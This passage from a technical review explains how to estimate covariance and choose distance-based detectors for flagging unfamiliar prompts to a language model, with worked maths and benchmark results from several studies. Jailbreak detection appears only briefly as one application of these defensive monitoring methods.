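With 5,000 prompts the matrix has an ordinary inverse and the software no longer complains, but the distances can be badly wrong. Suppose the mean $\mu$ is known and the covariance estimate is

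$$\hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(z_i-\mu)(z_i-\mu)^\top.$$

The average squared distance of the prompts used in the fit is then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(z_i-\mu)^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}(z_i-\mu) = \operatorname{tr}(\hat\Sigma^{-1}\hat\Sigma) = d.$$

This is pure algebra and holds for any data. A new familiar prompt played no part in the fit, so its deviations have the true covariance $\Sigma$. For Gaussian data, $n\hat\Sigma$ follows a Wishart distribution, and a standard result gives the mean of its inverse as $\Sigma^{-1}/(n-d-1)$. Therefore

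$$\mathbb{E}\left[(z-\mu)^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)\right] = \frac{n}{n-d-1}\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma) = \frac{dn}{n-d-1}.$$

For 4,096 dimensions, this gives:

| Reference prompts | Average on the fitting data | Average on new familiar prompts | Estimated variances if every true variance is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,096 | 22,680 | 0.009 to 3.6 |
| 10,000 | 4,096 | 6,939 | 0.13 to 2.7 |
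| 100,000 | 4,096 | 4,271 | 0.64 to 1.4 |

The last column, calculated from the Marčenko–Pastur law, explains the inflation. The law describes how the eigenvalues of an estimated covariance matrix spread out when $d$ and $n$ are of similar size. With 5,000 prompts, the fitting data happen to vary very little in some directions. New prompts vary normally in those directions, but the formula divides their squared deviation by 0.009 instead of 1.

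A threshold set on the fitting data therefore rejects too many new ordinary prompts. With 5,000 prompts, no fitting prompt can have a squared distance above 5,000, while new ordinary ones average 22,680, so the bank would reject practically all of them. Even with 100,000 prompts, a threshold that accepts 95% of the fitting prompts would be about 4,240 and would reject roughly 60% of new ordinary prompts. The threshold has to be set on prompts left out of the fit.

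Setting the threshold on held-out prompts corrects the threshold, but noise in the covariance estimate still makes the ranking less accurate. With $n$ reference prompts in $d$ dimensions, the gap between familiar and unfamiliar scores, measured in standard deviations, is multiplied by about $\sqrt{1-d/n}$ for a modest shift in a typical direction. This factor is 0.98 for 100,000 prompts, 0.77 for 10,000 and 0.43 for 5,000. For prompts five standard deviations out along one axis, the AUROC is only 0.58 with the true covariance and drops to about 0.53 with a covariance estimated from 5,000 reference prompts.

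Hotelling's $T^2$, a test of whether two samples have the same mean, has the same difficulty. When one sample is a single observation, the statistic is the squared Mahalanobis distance up to a constant factor. Robinson and Latimer (2025) point out in *Spectrally Robust Covariance Shrinkage for Hotelling's $T^2$ in High Dimensions* that the test is inconsistent when the dimension grows in proportion to the sample size, so a larger sample doesn't make detection reliable if the dimension grows with it.

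### Ridge and shrinkage

A larger ridge can reduce both problems. It takes only one addition per coordinate, but the operator has to choose $\varepsilon$ in the units of the activations, which differ between models and layers. If $\varepsilon$ is too small, the unobserved directions dominate the score, and if it is too large, every direction gets the same weight and the score becomes Euclidean distance.

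Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, varied the ridge on a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B. His vectors had only nine numbers, which summarised how the hidden states changed from layer to layer, and he had 200 or more reference prompts, so estimation error was small and the experiment isolates the effect of the ridge. For jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training, AUROC fell from 0.851 at a ridge of 0.0001 to 0.803 at 0.1 and 0.712 at 1. Euclidean distance scored 0.634. For spam, ridges up to 0.1 gave nearly the same result. For toxic conversations and hate speech, AUROC stayed below 0.5 at every setting, and a better covariance estimate would not have changed that, because those messages formed a tight group and on average lay closer to the reference mean than ordinary messages did.

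Shrinkage sets the size of the ridge relative to the data. It blends the estimated matrix with a multiple of the identity matrix:

$$\hat\Sigma_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\hat\Sigma + \alpha\bar\lambda I, \qquad \bar\lambda = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\hat\Sigma)}{d}.$$

Shrinkage moves each eigenvalue a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the average eigenvalue $\bar\lambda$. Dividing the resulting matrix by $1-\alpha$ doesn't change the ranking of prompts, so shrinkage gives the same ranking as adding a ridge of $\alpha\bar\lambda/(1-\alpha)$. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the ridge is one ninth of the average eigenvalue.

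Ledoit and Wolf's method sets $\alpha$ from the data by minimising the expected squared error between $\hat\Sigma_\alpha$ and the true covariance matrix. It requires no unfamiliar prompts and takes about as much computation as the covariance matrix itself. Talur and colleagues compared it with a fixed $\alpha$ of 0.1, the pseudo-inverse, and a diagonal matrix that keeps only the variances. The table gives each method's AUROC for each fine-tuned RoBERTa, averaged over 20 random training samples.

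| Data | Vectors used | Pseudo-inverse or plain inverse | Diagonal | Fixed shrinkage | Ledoit–Wolf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD, three broad categories | 15 | 0.714 | 0.948 | 0.949 | 0.949 |
| SNIPS, five categories | 25 | 0.766 | 0.905 | 0.902 | 0.902 |
| ROSTD | 60 | 0.851 | 0.939 | 0.944 | 0.943 |
| CLINC150, five per category | 750 | 0.943 | 0.944 | 0.948 | 0.948 |
| CLINC150, ten per category | 1,500 | 0.961 | 0.957 | 0.961 | 0.960 |

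With a few dozen vectors, all three remedies did much better than the pseudo-inverse. The differences among the remedies on these small sets were smaller than the variation between training samples, so the results don't show that Ledoit–Wolf is better than a fixed 10%. With 1,500 vectors, the plain inverse did about as well as the remedies. These results come from fine-tuned encoders with 768 dimensions. The vectors of a frozen decoder-only model may have a different spread of variances, so a fixed 10% might work less well for them.

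The Ledoit–Wolf criterion also isn't quite suited to the detector. It measures error in the covariance matrix, which depends most on the largest variances, while the Mahalanobis distance uses the inverse, which depends most on the smallest. Robinson and Latimer add that linear shrinkage has at most two adjustable parameters, which is often too few to describe thousands of eigenvalues, and that it can do poorly when the data contain many strongly correlated nuisance signals. Language model activations plausibly contain many such signals.

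Their alternative is nonlinear shrinkage, which keeps the estimated axes but gives each eigenvalue its own correction. In simulations and on real data, it detected up to 50% more anomalies than the leading competitors at a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000. It needs one eigendecomposition, which is practical at 4,096 dimensions. The main theory assumes data without heavy tails and more observations than dimensions, so the method is worth trying with 10,000 prompts but isn't an obvious choice with 500.

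### Truncation by principal components

Instead of correcting poorly estimated directions, an operator can drop them. The principal components are the axes of the covariance matrix, sorted by variance, and a truncated score adds up only the first $k$ terms:

$$M_k(z)^2 = \sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{l_j^2}{\lambda_j}.$$

With $k = 500$ and 5,000 prompts, the inflation formula gives an average of about 556 on familiar prompts not used for fitting, compared with 500 on the fitting data. The excess is 11% instead of 450%. This estimate is slightly optimistic because it treats the axes as chosen in advance. A query takes about 2 million multiplications instead of 17 million.

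Whether truncation helps depends on whether the high-variance or low-variance axes separate familiar prompts from unfamiliar ones, and the evidence conflicts. The most useful axes were the 120 with the most variance in Ren and colleagues' image model, but those beyond the first 150 in Podolskiy and colleagues' fine-tuned RoBERTa. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) shows why the usual rule of keeping the axes that explain most of the variance can go wrong. An image classifier that used only the first 9 axes was right 94.1% of the time, compared with 20.5% for one that used only axes 10 to 512, so the later axes were nearly useless for telling familiar categories apart. But unfamiliar and adversarial images varied more than familiar ones along those later axes. Variation there is suspicious because training does little to make ordinary inputs vary in those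 directions.

*A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2026), a larger study of image models, found no general rule for which axes to use. The study recomputed FPR95 using only the first $K$ axes, then only the last $K$. Some models came close to their best result with a few leading axes, while others needed most of the spectrum. One vision transformer did best with mainly the low-variance end. Large average gaps along individual axes didn't guarantee good detection, since the distributions can still overlap.

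So an operator can't choose the better end without unfamiliar examples. With few prompts, estimation error settles the matter in favour of the high-variance end, because chance makes the smallest variances look even smaller and the inverse then magnifies them. To avoid losing the other end completely, the operator can measure the squared length of the part of the vector that truncation drops:

$$r_k(z)^2 = \|z-\mu\|^2 - \sum_{j=1}^{k} l_j^2.$$

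Dividing this by its average on held-out ordinary prompts gives a second score. This score treats all the dropped directions alike, so it needs only one additional number, but it can't detect a prompt that is unusual in only a few of them.

To detect jailbreaks while a model is writing its answer, *TrajGuard* (2026) reduces the model's hidden states to their principal components and then applies shrinkage to the smaller covariance matrix.

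### Keeping only the variances

A diagonal covariance matrix sets every covariance to zero, so the score becomes

$$M_{\text{diag}}(z)^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{(z_i-\mu_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2}.$$

A diagonal covariance matrix stores 4,096 variances instead of the 8.4 million distinct entries of a full matrix, and scoring a query takes about as much compute as a cosine distance. The variances are easy to estimate because each is estimated on its own, using all the prompts. With 200 prompts and a known mean, the inflation factor is $n/(n-2)$, or about 1.01.

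The diagonal score ignores correlations between coordinates. Suppose two coordinates each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.99, so they usually rise and fall together. A prompt that deviates by (1, 1) follows this pattern, and one that deviates by (1, −1) breaks it. The diagonal score gives both a squared distance of 2, while the full matrix gives about 1 for the first and 200 for the second. The diagonal score also counts correlated coordinates repeatedly, so if 100 coordinates all reflect message length, it penalises a long message 100 times.

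*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the diagonal version with 4,096 dimensions. For Llama-3-8B, it subtracts each layer's last-token vector from the next layer's and scores the difference. It reports that the clearest anomalies appear in coordinates where ordinary prompts vary little, and dividing by the standard deviation amplifies these. It then uses Ledoit–Wolf to combine the layers' scores. Using Ledoit–Wolf only for this step is sensible because there are only a few dozen layers, and a matrix of that size is easy to estimate.

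### Pooling over categories

The distance to the nearest category mean uses one covariance matrix for all categories, estimated from the pooled deviations:

$$\hat\Sigma_{\text{pool}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\sum_{i \in c}(z_i-\mu_c)(z_i-\mu_c)^\top.$$

A bank with 20 prompts in each of ten categories then has 200 deviations for one matrix, instead of 20 for each of ten matrices. Pooling doesn't solve the rank problem. Subtracting each category's mean removes one degree of freedom, so with $n$ prompts in $C$ categories the rank is at most $n - C$, which is 190 in this example. With one prompt per category, every deviation is zero, so the matrix is zero too.

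The pooled matrix is an average of the category matrices, weighted by the number of prompts. If 80% of the bank's reference prompts are about interest rates, the matrix mostly describes how questions about interest rates vary. Giving every category the same number of prompts removes this imbalance, although all categories still share one matrix. *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (Linderman et al., 2026) proposes a compromise in which each category has its own covariance, estimated partly from the other categories' data. On an image benchmark, this helped most when the categories differed in covariance and had few examples each.

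### Robust estimation

Talur and colleagues call shrinkage and the diagonal matrix robust estimators, meaning robust to small samples. Neither protects against bad data, such as transfer requests left in the bank's reference set by mistake. The standard protection against bad data is the minimum covariance determinant, which searches for the subset of, say, 75% of the prompts whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, roughly the most compact subset. A common algorithm starts with a random subset, computes its mean and covariance, keeps the 75% of all prompts nearest to that mean, and repeats until the determinant stops falling. It runs from many random starts, then scales the final matrix up because the most compact part of the data understates the variance.

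In 4,096 dimensions this is rarely practical. If the subsets have no more prompts than dimensions, their covariance matrices all have a determinant of zero, so the determinant can't be used to choose between them. A common rule of thumb is to use five times as many prompts as dimensions, or about 20,000. The operator therefore has to reduce the vectors first, for example to 50 principal components. But ordinary principal components are also sensitive to outliers, so a cluster of bad prompts can determine some of the axes.

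A more serious objection is that the estimator can't distinguish mistakes from small, distant groups that belong in the data, so it would also discard groups like the 20 Swahili conversations that Feng and colleagues added on purpose. For the bank, it is safer to have someone read the reference prompts the method flags than to drop them automatically.

### Very large coordinates and rounding

In many language models, a few coordinates of the hidden state have values hundreds of times larger than the rest. Rescaling a coordinate doesn't change the exact Mahalanobis distance, because the covariance matrix compensates for it, but it does change the distance when the covariance estimate uses ridge, shrinkage or truncation.

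For example, suppose one coordinate has a variance of a million and the other 4,095 have a variance of 1. The average variance is about 245, so even shrinkage with $\alpha = 0.01$ adds about 2.45 to every variance and more than triples the variances of 1. The first principal component would consist almost entirely of the large coordinate. The operator can avoid both effects by first dividing every coordinate by its standard deviation in the reference set. Leaving the first token out when averaging over tokens also helps, since it often has the most extreme values.

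Rounding causes a different problem. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that can store only multiples of 0.5 between 64 and 128. If a coordinate has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 0.1, it is stored as 100 for about 99% of prompts. A value of 100.26 rounds to 100.5 and adds about 80 to the squared distance, instead of the 6.8 that exact arithmetic would give. Converting the vectors to a longer format afterwards does not restore the lost digits. The loss at 16 bits was negligible for the sentence vectors that Liu and colleagues tested, but this doesn't rule out problems in a layer with a few huge coordinates.

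Inverting the covariance matrix requires more numerical precision than running the model. A 32-bit number has about seven significant digits, and if the largest variance is ten million times the smallest, the inversion can make all of them inaccurate. In 64-bit arithmetic, about nine accurate digits remain, and the matrix takes up 134 megabytes, which is small compared with the model. Subtracting the mean before multiplying the vectors together also avoids computing small variances as differences between huge numbers.

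### Vector length and heavy tails

All the calculations above assume Gaussian data, and Gaussian vectors in high dimensions have almost the same length. With 4,096 coordinates of mean zero and variance 1, the length is 64, give or take 0.7. The lengths of real vectors can vary much more. A prompt whose vector is 10% longer has a squared distance 21% larger. That is an increase of about 860, more than nine times the standard deviation of the squared distance among ordinary prompts under the Gaussian assumption.

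*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) reports this problem in image models. In SwinV2-B, a strong image classifier with 1,024-number vectors, the lengths of the training vectors had much heavier tails than the lengths of vectors drawn from the fitted Gaussians. Longer vectors got higher scores, whether or not the image was familiar. Many unfamiliar images had short vectors, so the score failed to flag them. This also explains some failures on plain black or other single-colour images, which produce weak activations.

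Their remedy is to divide every vector by its length before estimating the means and the covariance, and to do the same with each new input:

$$\hat z = \frac{z}{\|z\|}, \qquad M_{++}(z)^2 = \min_c\,(\hat z-\hat\mu_c)^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}(\hat z-\hat\mu_c).$$

The hats on $\mu_c$ and $\Sigma$ mean that both are computed from the normalised vectors. Like cosine distance, the new score depends only on a vector's direction, but it still accounts for some changes of direction being more common than others. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the long message A and the very long message C both normalise to (1, 0), so the score can't distinguish them. An operator who wants to catch prompts like C has to monitor length separately.

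Müller and Hein tested 44 ImageNet classifiers on five sets of unfamiliar images. Normalisation lowered the average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9% for the plain Mahalanobis distance and from 41.8% to 38.9% for the relative version. For SwinV2-B, FPR95 fell from 41.6% to 26.7%, and the number of failed tests with synthetic noise images fell from 10 of 17 to none. Normalisation made the plain distance perform worse on three of the 44 models. Two were vision transformers whose vector lengths were already close to what a Gaussian predicts, which supports the explanation that normalisation helps by correcting lengths that do not fit a Gaussian. For the larger of the two, FPR95 rose from 21.0% to 23.9%.

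Janiak and colleagues treat normalisation as a matter of degree. They divide each vector by a power of its length:

$$\phi_\beta(z) = \frac{z}{\|z\|^\beta}.$$

At $\beta = 0$ the vector is unchanged, and at $\beta = 1$ it has length 1. At $\beta = 0.5$, a vector four times as long as another ends up twice as long, and a negative $\beta$ increases the differences in length. The best $\beta$ varied widely between models and between sets of unfamiliar images, and was sometimes negative.

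To choose $\beta$ without unfamiliar images, they compute two properties of the familiar vectors. The local intrinsic dimension, $m$, estimates the number of directions in which the data spread out around a typical point, based on its 50 nearest neighbours. The spectral slope, $s$, measures how fast the logarithm of the within-category variance falls from one axis to the next. Models with a lower product $m|s|$ tended to have a lower FPR95, with a correlation of about 0.85 in magnitude. For a single model, they try values of $\beta$ from −2 to 2 and choose the one at which the product has its most pronounced turning point.

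The table gives the average FPR95 over 12 image models and five sets of unfamiliar images.

| Treatment of length | Mahalanobis distance | Relative Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| None ($\beta = 0$) | 37.2% | 37.2% |
| Unit length ($\beta = 1$) | 36.0% | 36.1% |
| $\beta$ chosen for each model | 35.3% | 35.8% |

The gain from unit length is only 1.2 percentage points here, compared with 7.6 in Müller and Hein's study. The two papers used different collections of models, so the benefit evidently depends on the model. Choosing $\beta$ adds less than one point on average. The gain was somewhat larger on near unfamiliar images, where Janiak and colleagues report that the share the detector lets through fell from 59.0% to 57.8%, but a detector that misses more than half of these images is still weak. The selection rule is also hard to justify in general, because a low product is good across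 models, yet the rule usually picks a maximum within a model. The paper acknowledges that the two relationships need not agree, so it is risky to apply the rule to a language model without testing it.

Both studies used only image models, and results for text may well differ. In frozen language models, a large shared offset can dominate every vector, making all the lengths nearly equal. Dividing each vector by its length is then nearly the same as dividing by a constant, which leaves Mahalanobis distance unchanged. Llama-type models also have a normalisation step after the last layer that removes most of the variation in length, so the effect of dividing by length depends on whether the detector reads the vector before or after it.

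Saghir ran the closest test on a language model, again using nine summary features instead of raw hidden states. With non-toxic online comments as the reference set, he subtracted the reference mean, scaled the vectors to unit length and refitted the covariance. AUROC for toxic comments rose from 0.467 to 0.521, with a 95% interval of 0.497 to 0.545. The improvement was real, but the interval includes 0.5, so the result may still be no better than guessing. A bank can check whether scores rise with vector length by plotting one against the other for held-out ordinary prompts, which requires no unfamiliar prompts. If they do, normalisation is worth trying.

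### Choosing for 200, 5,000 and 100,000 prompts

These recommendations are for a frozen model with 4,096 dimensions. In each case, the operator should first divide every coordinate by its standard deviation and should set the threshold on additional prompts.

| Reference prompts | Recommended estimate | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | Diagonal covariance | The full matrix leaves at least 3,897 directions unobserved, while each variance is accurate to about 10% |
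| 5,000 | Full covariance with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage | The plain inverse exists but inflates new distances more than fivefold |
| 100,000 | Full covariance in 64-bit arithmetic, with a tiny ridge as a numerical safeguard | The inflation is only about 4%, and the matrix captures correlations |

At 200 prompts, the choice between the diagonal matrix and Ledoit–Wolf is close, and Talur and colleagues' results would support either. The diagonal matrix is simpler and has nothing to tune. Cosine and nearest-neighbour distance are also reasonable at this size because they need no covariance matrix.

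At 5,000, truncating to a few hundred components is a good alternative if the operator also monitors the length of the dropped part. Nonlinear shrinkage may do better than either, but it still needs to be tested on language model activations.

With 100,000 prompts, the operator has enough data to compare truncated, pooled and robust versions, provided that the prompts are distinct. A set of 10,000 distinct prompts repeated ten times each has the same covariance matrix, and the same inflation, as the 10,000 alone. The bank should therefore remove duplicates before counting its prompts.

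## How well distance finds prompts from another domain

With a narrow reference set, a distance detector should catch almost every prompt from a distant domain, but it may miss many from a neighbouring one. The main evidence for decoder-only models comes from Liu and colleagues' tests on LLaMA, since earlier work tested only much smaller models such as GPT-2.

### Frozen LLaMA models

Besides Mahalanobis and cosine distance, Liu and colleagues computed two scores from the frozen model's output. One is the probability of the most likely category name. The other, the energy score, combines the model's raw outputs for all the category names. Both scores use only the first token of each name, because a name such as "positive" can take several tokens.

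For the far test, the reference texts were either sentences from film reviews (SST-2) or posts from online discussion groups (20 Newsgroups). The unfamiliar texts came from other datasets, including general-knowledge questions, logical-inference exercises and sentences collected for translation. Both distances had an AUROC of at least 0.99 and an FPR95 below 1% at every model size. The output scores did far worse. With newsgroup posts as the reference set, their AUROC ranged from 0.441 to 0.622, because a model without fine-tuning rarely replies with a category name.

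These datasets differ in prompt length and format as well as subject, so the far test is easier than it sounds. The near test removes most of those differences. It uses queries from half of the banking categories in CLINC150 as the reference set and treats queries from the other half as unfamiliar, then does the same for travel. The table gives each AUROC, with FPR95 in brackets.

| Model | Banking, Mahalanobis | Banking, cosine | Travel, Mahalanobis | Travel, cosine |
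|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.896 (56.8%) | 0.891 (58.7%) | 0.895 (68.0%) | 0.887 (73.8%) |
| 13B | 0.905 (40.8%) | 0.903 (51.4%) | 0.942 (48.5%) | 0.922 (73.0%) |
| 30B | 0.895 (47.2%) | 0.910 (42.4%) | 0.926 (45.8%) | 0.928 (52.3%) |
| 65B | 0.951 (25.5%) | 0.956 (20.0%) | 0.959 (18.2%) | 0.976 (7.6%) |

A bank using the 7B model would accept more than half of the requests from missing categories, despite an AUROC of 0.896. With the 65B model and Mahalanobis distance, it would still accept a quarter of them. Liu and colleagues conclude that near detection improves with scale. The largest model is clearly the best, but the evidence for a steady trend is weak because the 30B model has a lower AUROC than the 13B model in both domains with Mahalanobis distance.

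The reference sets were also small. CLINC150's standard validation split has 20 queries per category, so half of the banking categories would provide only about 150 prompts, far fewer than the 4,096 dimensions of the 7B model. Mahalanobis distance might do better with more data.

For frozen models, Mahalanobis distance has a higher AUROC than cosine distance in ten of the 16 comparisons across four models and four reference sets. Cosine distance has the higher AUROC in five, and one is a tie. Cosine distance has a clear advantage only when the reference set is tiny, so these results don't really support the paper's headline finding that it outperforms the other scores.

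### Fine-tuning, single examples and 8-bit weights

Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned the 7B model to write the category name after each query. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. With all the banking training data, fine-tuning raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance from 0.896 to 0.958 and lowered its FPR95 from 56.8% to 23.1%. For cosine distance, AUROC rose from 0.891 to 0.964 and FPR95 fell from 58.7% to 14.7%. The fine-tuned 7B model was slightly better at this task than the frozen 65B model.

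The form of the fine-tuning matters. Replacing the model's output layer with a classifier, as earlier studies of small models had done, made the model overfit more and every detector perform worse. Uppaal and colleagues found that fine-tuning damaged detection in RoBERTa, but this may therefore not carry over to a chatbot that learns to write out its answers.

With one training example per category, Mahalanobis distance scored 0.5 on all four reference sets. Cosine distance scored 0.991 on newsgroup posts, 0.954 on film reviews, 0.910 on travel and 0.905 on banking. The banking score is slightly better than the frozen model's 0.891 with the full validation set. Half of the unfamiliar banking queries were still not flagged, but five examples per category reduced that to about a quarter.

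Storing the model's weights in 8 bits, which operators do to save memory, lowers the accuracy of cosine distance nearly as much as that of Mahalanobis distance. On the film-review test, the AUROC of cosine distance fell from 0.990 to 0.960. This was an easy test with far prompts, and the loss could be larger on near prompts. An operator who serves the model in 8 bits should compute the reference vectors with the 8-bit version and test it separately.

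### Are the vectors isotropic?

Liu and colleagues attribute the success of cosine distance to isotropy, meaning that a large model's vectors spread evenly in all directions, whereas RoBERTa's lie in a narrow cone. As evidence, they report that the mean cosine similarity on CLINC150 at the last layer was 0.47 for LLaMA-7B and 0.999 for RoBERTa. LLaMA-7B's mean was higher on the banking queries alone (0.55) and on the travel queries alone (0.53).

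A mean cosine of 0.47 is still a long way from isotropy. If vectors of 4,096 numbers pointed in random directions, the cosines between them would average zero with a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016. A typical angle would be 90 degrees, while 0.47 corresponds to about 62 degrees and 0.999 to less than 3. The mean cosine also measures how much the vectors have in common. Scale $n$ vectors to length 1 and average them. If $a$ is their mean cosine, then

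$$\left\|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{z_i}{\|z_i\|}\right\|^2 = \frac{1}{n}+\frac{n-1}{n}\,a \approx a.$$

By this measure, one shared direction accounts for about 47% of the squared length of LLaMA's vectors and 99.9% of RoBERTa's. LLaMA's vectors are therefore anisotropic, but less so than RoBERTa's.

The explanation also predicts that cosine distance should fail on RoBERTa, and the paper's own comparison contradicts this. With newsgroup posts as the reference set, cosine distance on a frozen RoBERTa had an AUROC of 0.998, the same as on LLaMA-7B. RoBERTa was worse with film reviews, at 0.919 against 0.990, so anisotropy may do some harm. But AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and a detector can rank cosines of 0.9985 and 0.9995 as easily as 0.2 and 0.8. Suppose every vector consists of the same large component of length $c$, which is also the reference mean, plus a small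 remainder $r$ at right angles to it. Then

$$1-\cos(z,\mu) \approx \frac{\|r\|^2}{2c^2}.$$

The shared component makes all the distances tiny but doesn't change their order. Cosine distance then ranks prompts by their Euclidean distance from the mean, which is often a reasonable score.

Other research makes it unlikely that language models are generally isotropic. Researchers often attribute anisotropy to rare tokens, whose vectors training keeps pushing in the same direction. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) tested this explanation on models that build their vectors from characters or bytes and so have no rare word pieces. All of these models had markedly anisotropic vectors in at least one layer, and the purely character- and byte-based ones seemed even more anisotropic than the others. Every layer of every speech model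 had a mean cosine similarity of at least 0.2. Most vision Transformers were also anisotropic in some layers, though MiT was an exception.

They then looked for a cause in self-attention, which combines information from different tokens in a Transformer. It computes a query and a key vector for each token, and the dot product of one token's query with another's key determines how much the first token draws on the second. As BERT trained, the average query and the average key moved along the same line, in the same or opposite directions. This produced larger dot products and let attention concentrate on a few tokens. Even an untrained layer with BERT's starting weights gave outputs slightly more similar to each other than its inputs were.

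"Inherent" is a little strong given the MiT exception, though *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026), which follows EuroBERT, Pythia and SmolLM2 through training, still describes anisotropy that way. Godey and colleagues measured individual tokens in small models such as GPT-2 and T5, so their results don't refute the LLaMA figure. The choice of layer may explain much of the apparent conflict. The *shape of learning* paper from AIRI, a Russian research institute, reports that anisotropy in decoders is close to 1 in the central layers and lower at the beginning and end, and that its peak rises during training. The two measures may not be on the same scale, but the pattern suggests that Liu and colleagues took their figure from one of the least anisotropic parts of the model.

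A simpler explanation, that cosine distance needs no covariance matrix, fits the results better. If that is the reason, cosine distance should be far ahead with one example and about equal with plenty of data, and it was. The 0.47 figure may not hold for a bank that uses a middle layer. Measuring the mean cosine of the bank's own prompts at that layer takes a few minutes, and the vectors can be centred if the value is high.

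### Topic, sentiment and tone

*TEXT-ADBENCH* (Xiao and Fan, 2026) covers more kinds of contrast than the few in the LLaMA tests. It turns eight text-classification collections into twelve detection tasks, converts every text into a vector in 33 ways, and applies ten detectors to each set of vectors. The first AUROC column below is the average over the ten detectors for one version of Llama 3. The second is for nearest-neighbour distance with whichever of the 33 conversion methods did best on that task.

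| Familiar texts | Unfamiliar texts | Llama 3, average detector | Nearest neighbour, best vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia entries on educational institutions | Entries on companies, artists, athletes and office-holders | 0.982 | 0.999 |
| News about earnings and acquisitions | Other news | 0.922 | 0.966 |
| Ordinary text messages | Spam | 0.866 | 0.946 |
| Emails from two busy accounts | Emails from accounts with a single message | 0.799 | 0.928 |
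| Positive sentences from film reviews (SST-2) | Negative ones | 0.696 | 0.801 |
| Psychology abstracts | Abstracts from six other fields | 0.636 | 0.809 |
| Posts from 19 newsgroups | For-sale notices | 0.601 | 0.746 |
| Positive film reviews (IMDB) | Negative ones | 0.506 | 0.734 |

The second column is optimistic because choosing the best vectors requires labelled unfamiliar texts. The first also differs somewhat from what a bank would get from an ordinary chatbot, because the open models in the benchmark (Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral) had extra training to produce vectors for whole texts. With Wikipedia entries on companies as the reference set, Llama 3 scored 0.668 after the simplest form of that training and 0.873 after the most elaborate. Averaging over ten detectors hides differences between them, and neither Mahalanobis distance nor cosine distance to a centroid is among the ten.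 Llama 3 dates from 2024, so newer models may well separate some of these texts better.

Even so, the low score for sentiment is hard to attribute to a poor choice of vectors. On the longer IMDB reviews, the average detector scored between 0.437 and 0.565 with all 33 versions. Single sentences from reviews were easier, but the highest average was only 0.720.

The models can still tell praise from criticism. Xiao and Fan also gave the chat version of Mistral 7B 100 familiar texts in its prompt and asked it to rate how abnormal new texts were. It scored 0.731 on IMDB and 0.821 on SST-2, while nearest-neighbour distance with Mistral vectors scored 0.547 and 0.537 in the same test. Averaged over all twelve tasks, nearest-neighbour distance did better, scoring 0.792 against 0.559 for prompting. A current model would probably do much better when asked directly. The sentiment results illustrate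 a limitation of distance, which adds up differences of every kind. Positive and negative reviews share a format and much of their vocabulary about plots and actors, so the difference in opinion may add little to the total.

Detectors also have trouble with text that differs mainly in tone. *TAD-Bench* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combined eight embedding models with eight detectors and tested them on spam, fake news and offensive language. Many combinations scored above 0.8 on spam, but they rarely exceeded 0.6 on hate speech and offensive language. One spam email, which advertised painkillers and repeated letters inside the drug names, lay at the edge of the ordinary emails, while a tweet calling everyone in the #metoo movement racist lay in the middle of the ordinary tweets. On fake news, the best combination reached 0.954 for false claims about COVID-19 but only 0.792 for a set of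 political statements, where spotting a falsehood may require outside knowledge.

A bank therefore shouldn't expect a distance score to pick out abusive customers, because an insulting message about a lost card has nearly the same content as a polite one.

### Nearest neighbours against other detectors

Both benchmarks support nearest-neighbour distance as a default. Cao and colleagues found it was one of the two most robust methods at default settings. The other, INNE, takes a random sample of texts, draws a sphere around each one that reaches to its nearest neighbour in the sample, and treats texts that fall in large spheres as unusual. Cao and colleagues left the unusual texts, about 3% of the total, in the data instead of providing a clean reference set, so their test is relevant to operators who build a reference set from raw logs.

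In Xiao and Fan's benchmark, nearest-neighbour distance with $k = 3$ had the highest average AUROC, 0.907, when each method used its best vectors on each task. A one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the familiar texts, had 0.897. An autoencoder had 0.895. This is a network that learns to compress and reconstruct familiar vectors, and it scores a new vector by its reconstruction error. Across all 33 versions of the vectors, the autoencoder had the highest average, 0.789, and nearest-neighbour distance was third with 0.777. An operator usually can't tell beforehand which vectors will work best, so the second comparison is closer to practice. The differences are small, though, and nearest-neighbour distance requires no training.

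*NLP-ADBench*, a benchmark from 2024, compared 11 detectors on eight text collections, using vectors from BERT and an OpenAI embedding model. According to Cao and colleagues, it found that no single method was best and that detection was better with higher-dimensional vectors.

None of the three benchmarks settles whether nearest neighbours or Mahalanobis distance is better. *AP-OOD* compared the two on a model that summarises BBC news, using articles from other publishers, Reddit posts and chat dialogues as the unfamiliar texts. Mahalanobis distance did better on the vectors of the input articles, averaging 0.884 against 0.804, but nearest neighbours did better on the vectors of the generated summaries, with 0.885 against 0.860. Even within a single model, the better method can therefore depend on which vectors the detector uses.

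### Distance against likelihood

Flagging prompts to which a language model assigns a low probability penalizes long prompts, because a text's log-likelihood is a sum over its tokens and each token lowers it. A 300-token post with an average log-probability of −3 per token has a total of −900, while a 20-token sentence with an average of −4 has a total of −80. The sentence therefore counts as more likely, even though its tokens are less predictable on average.

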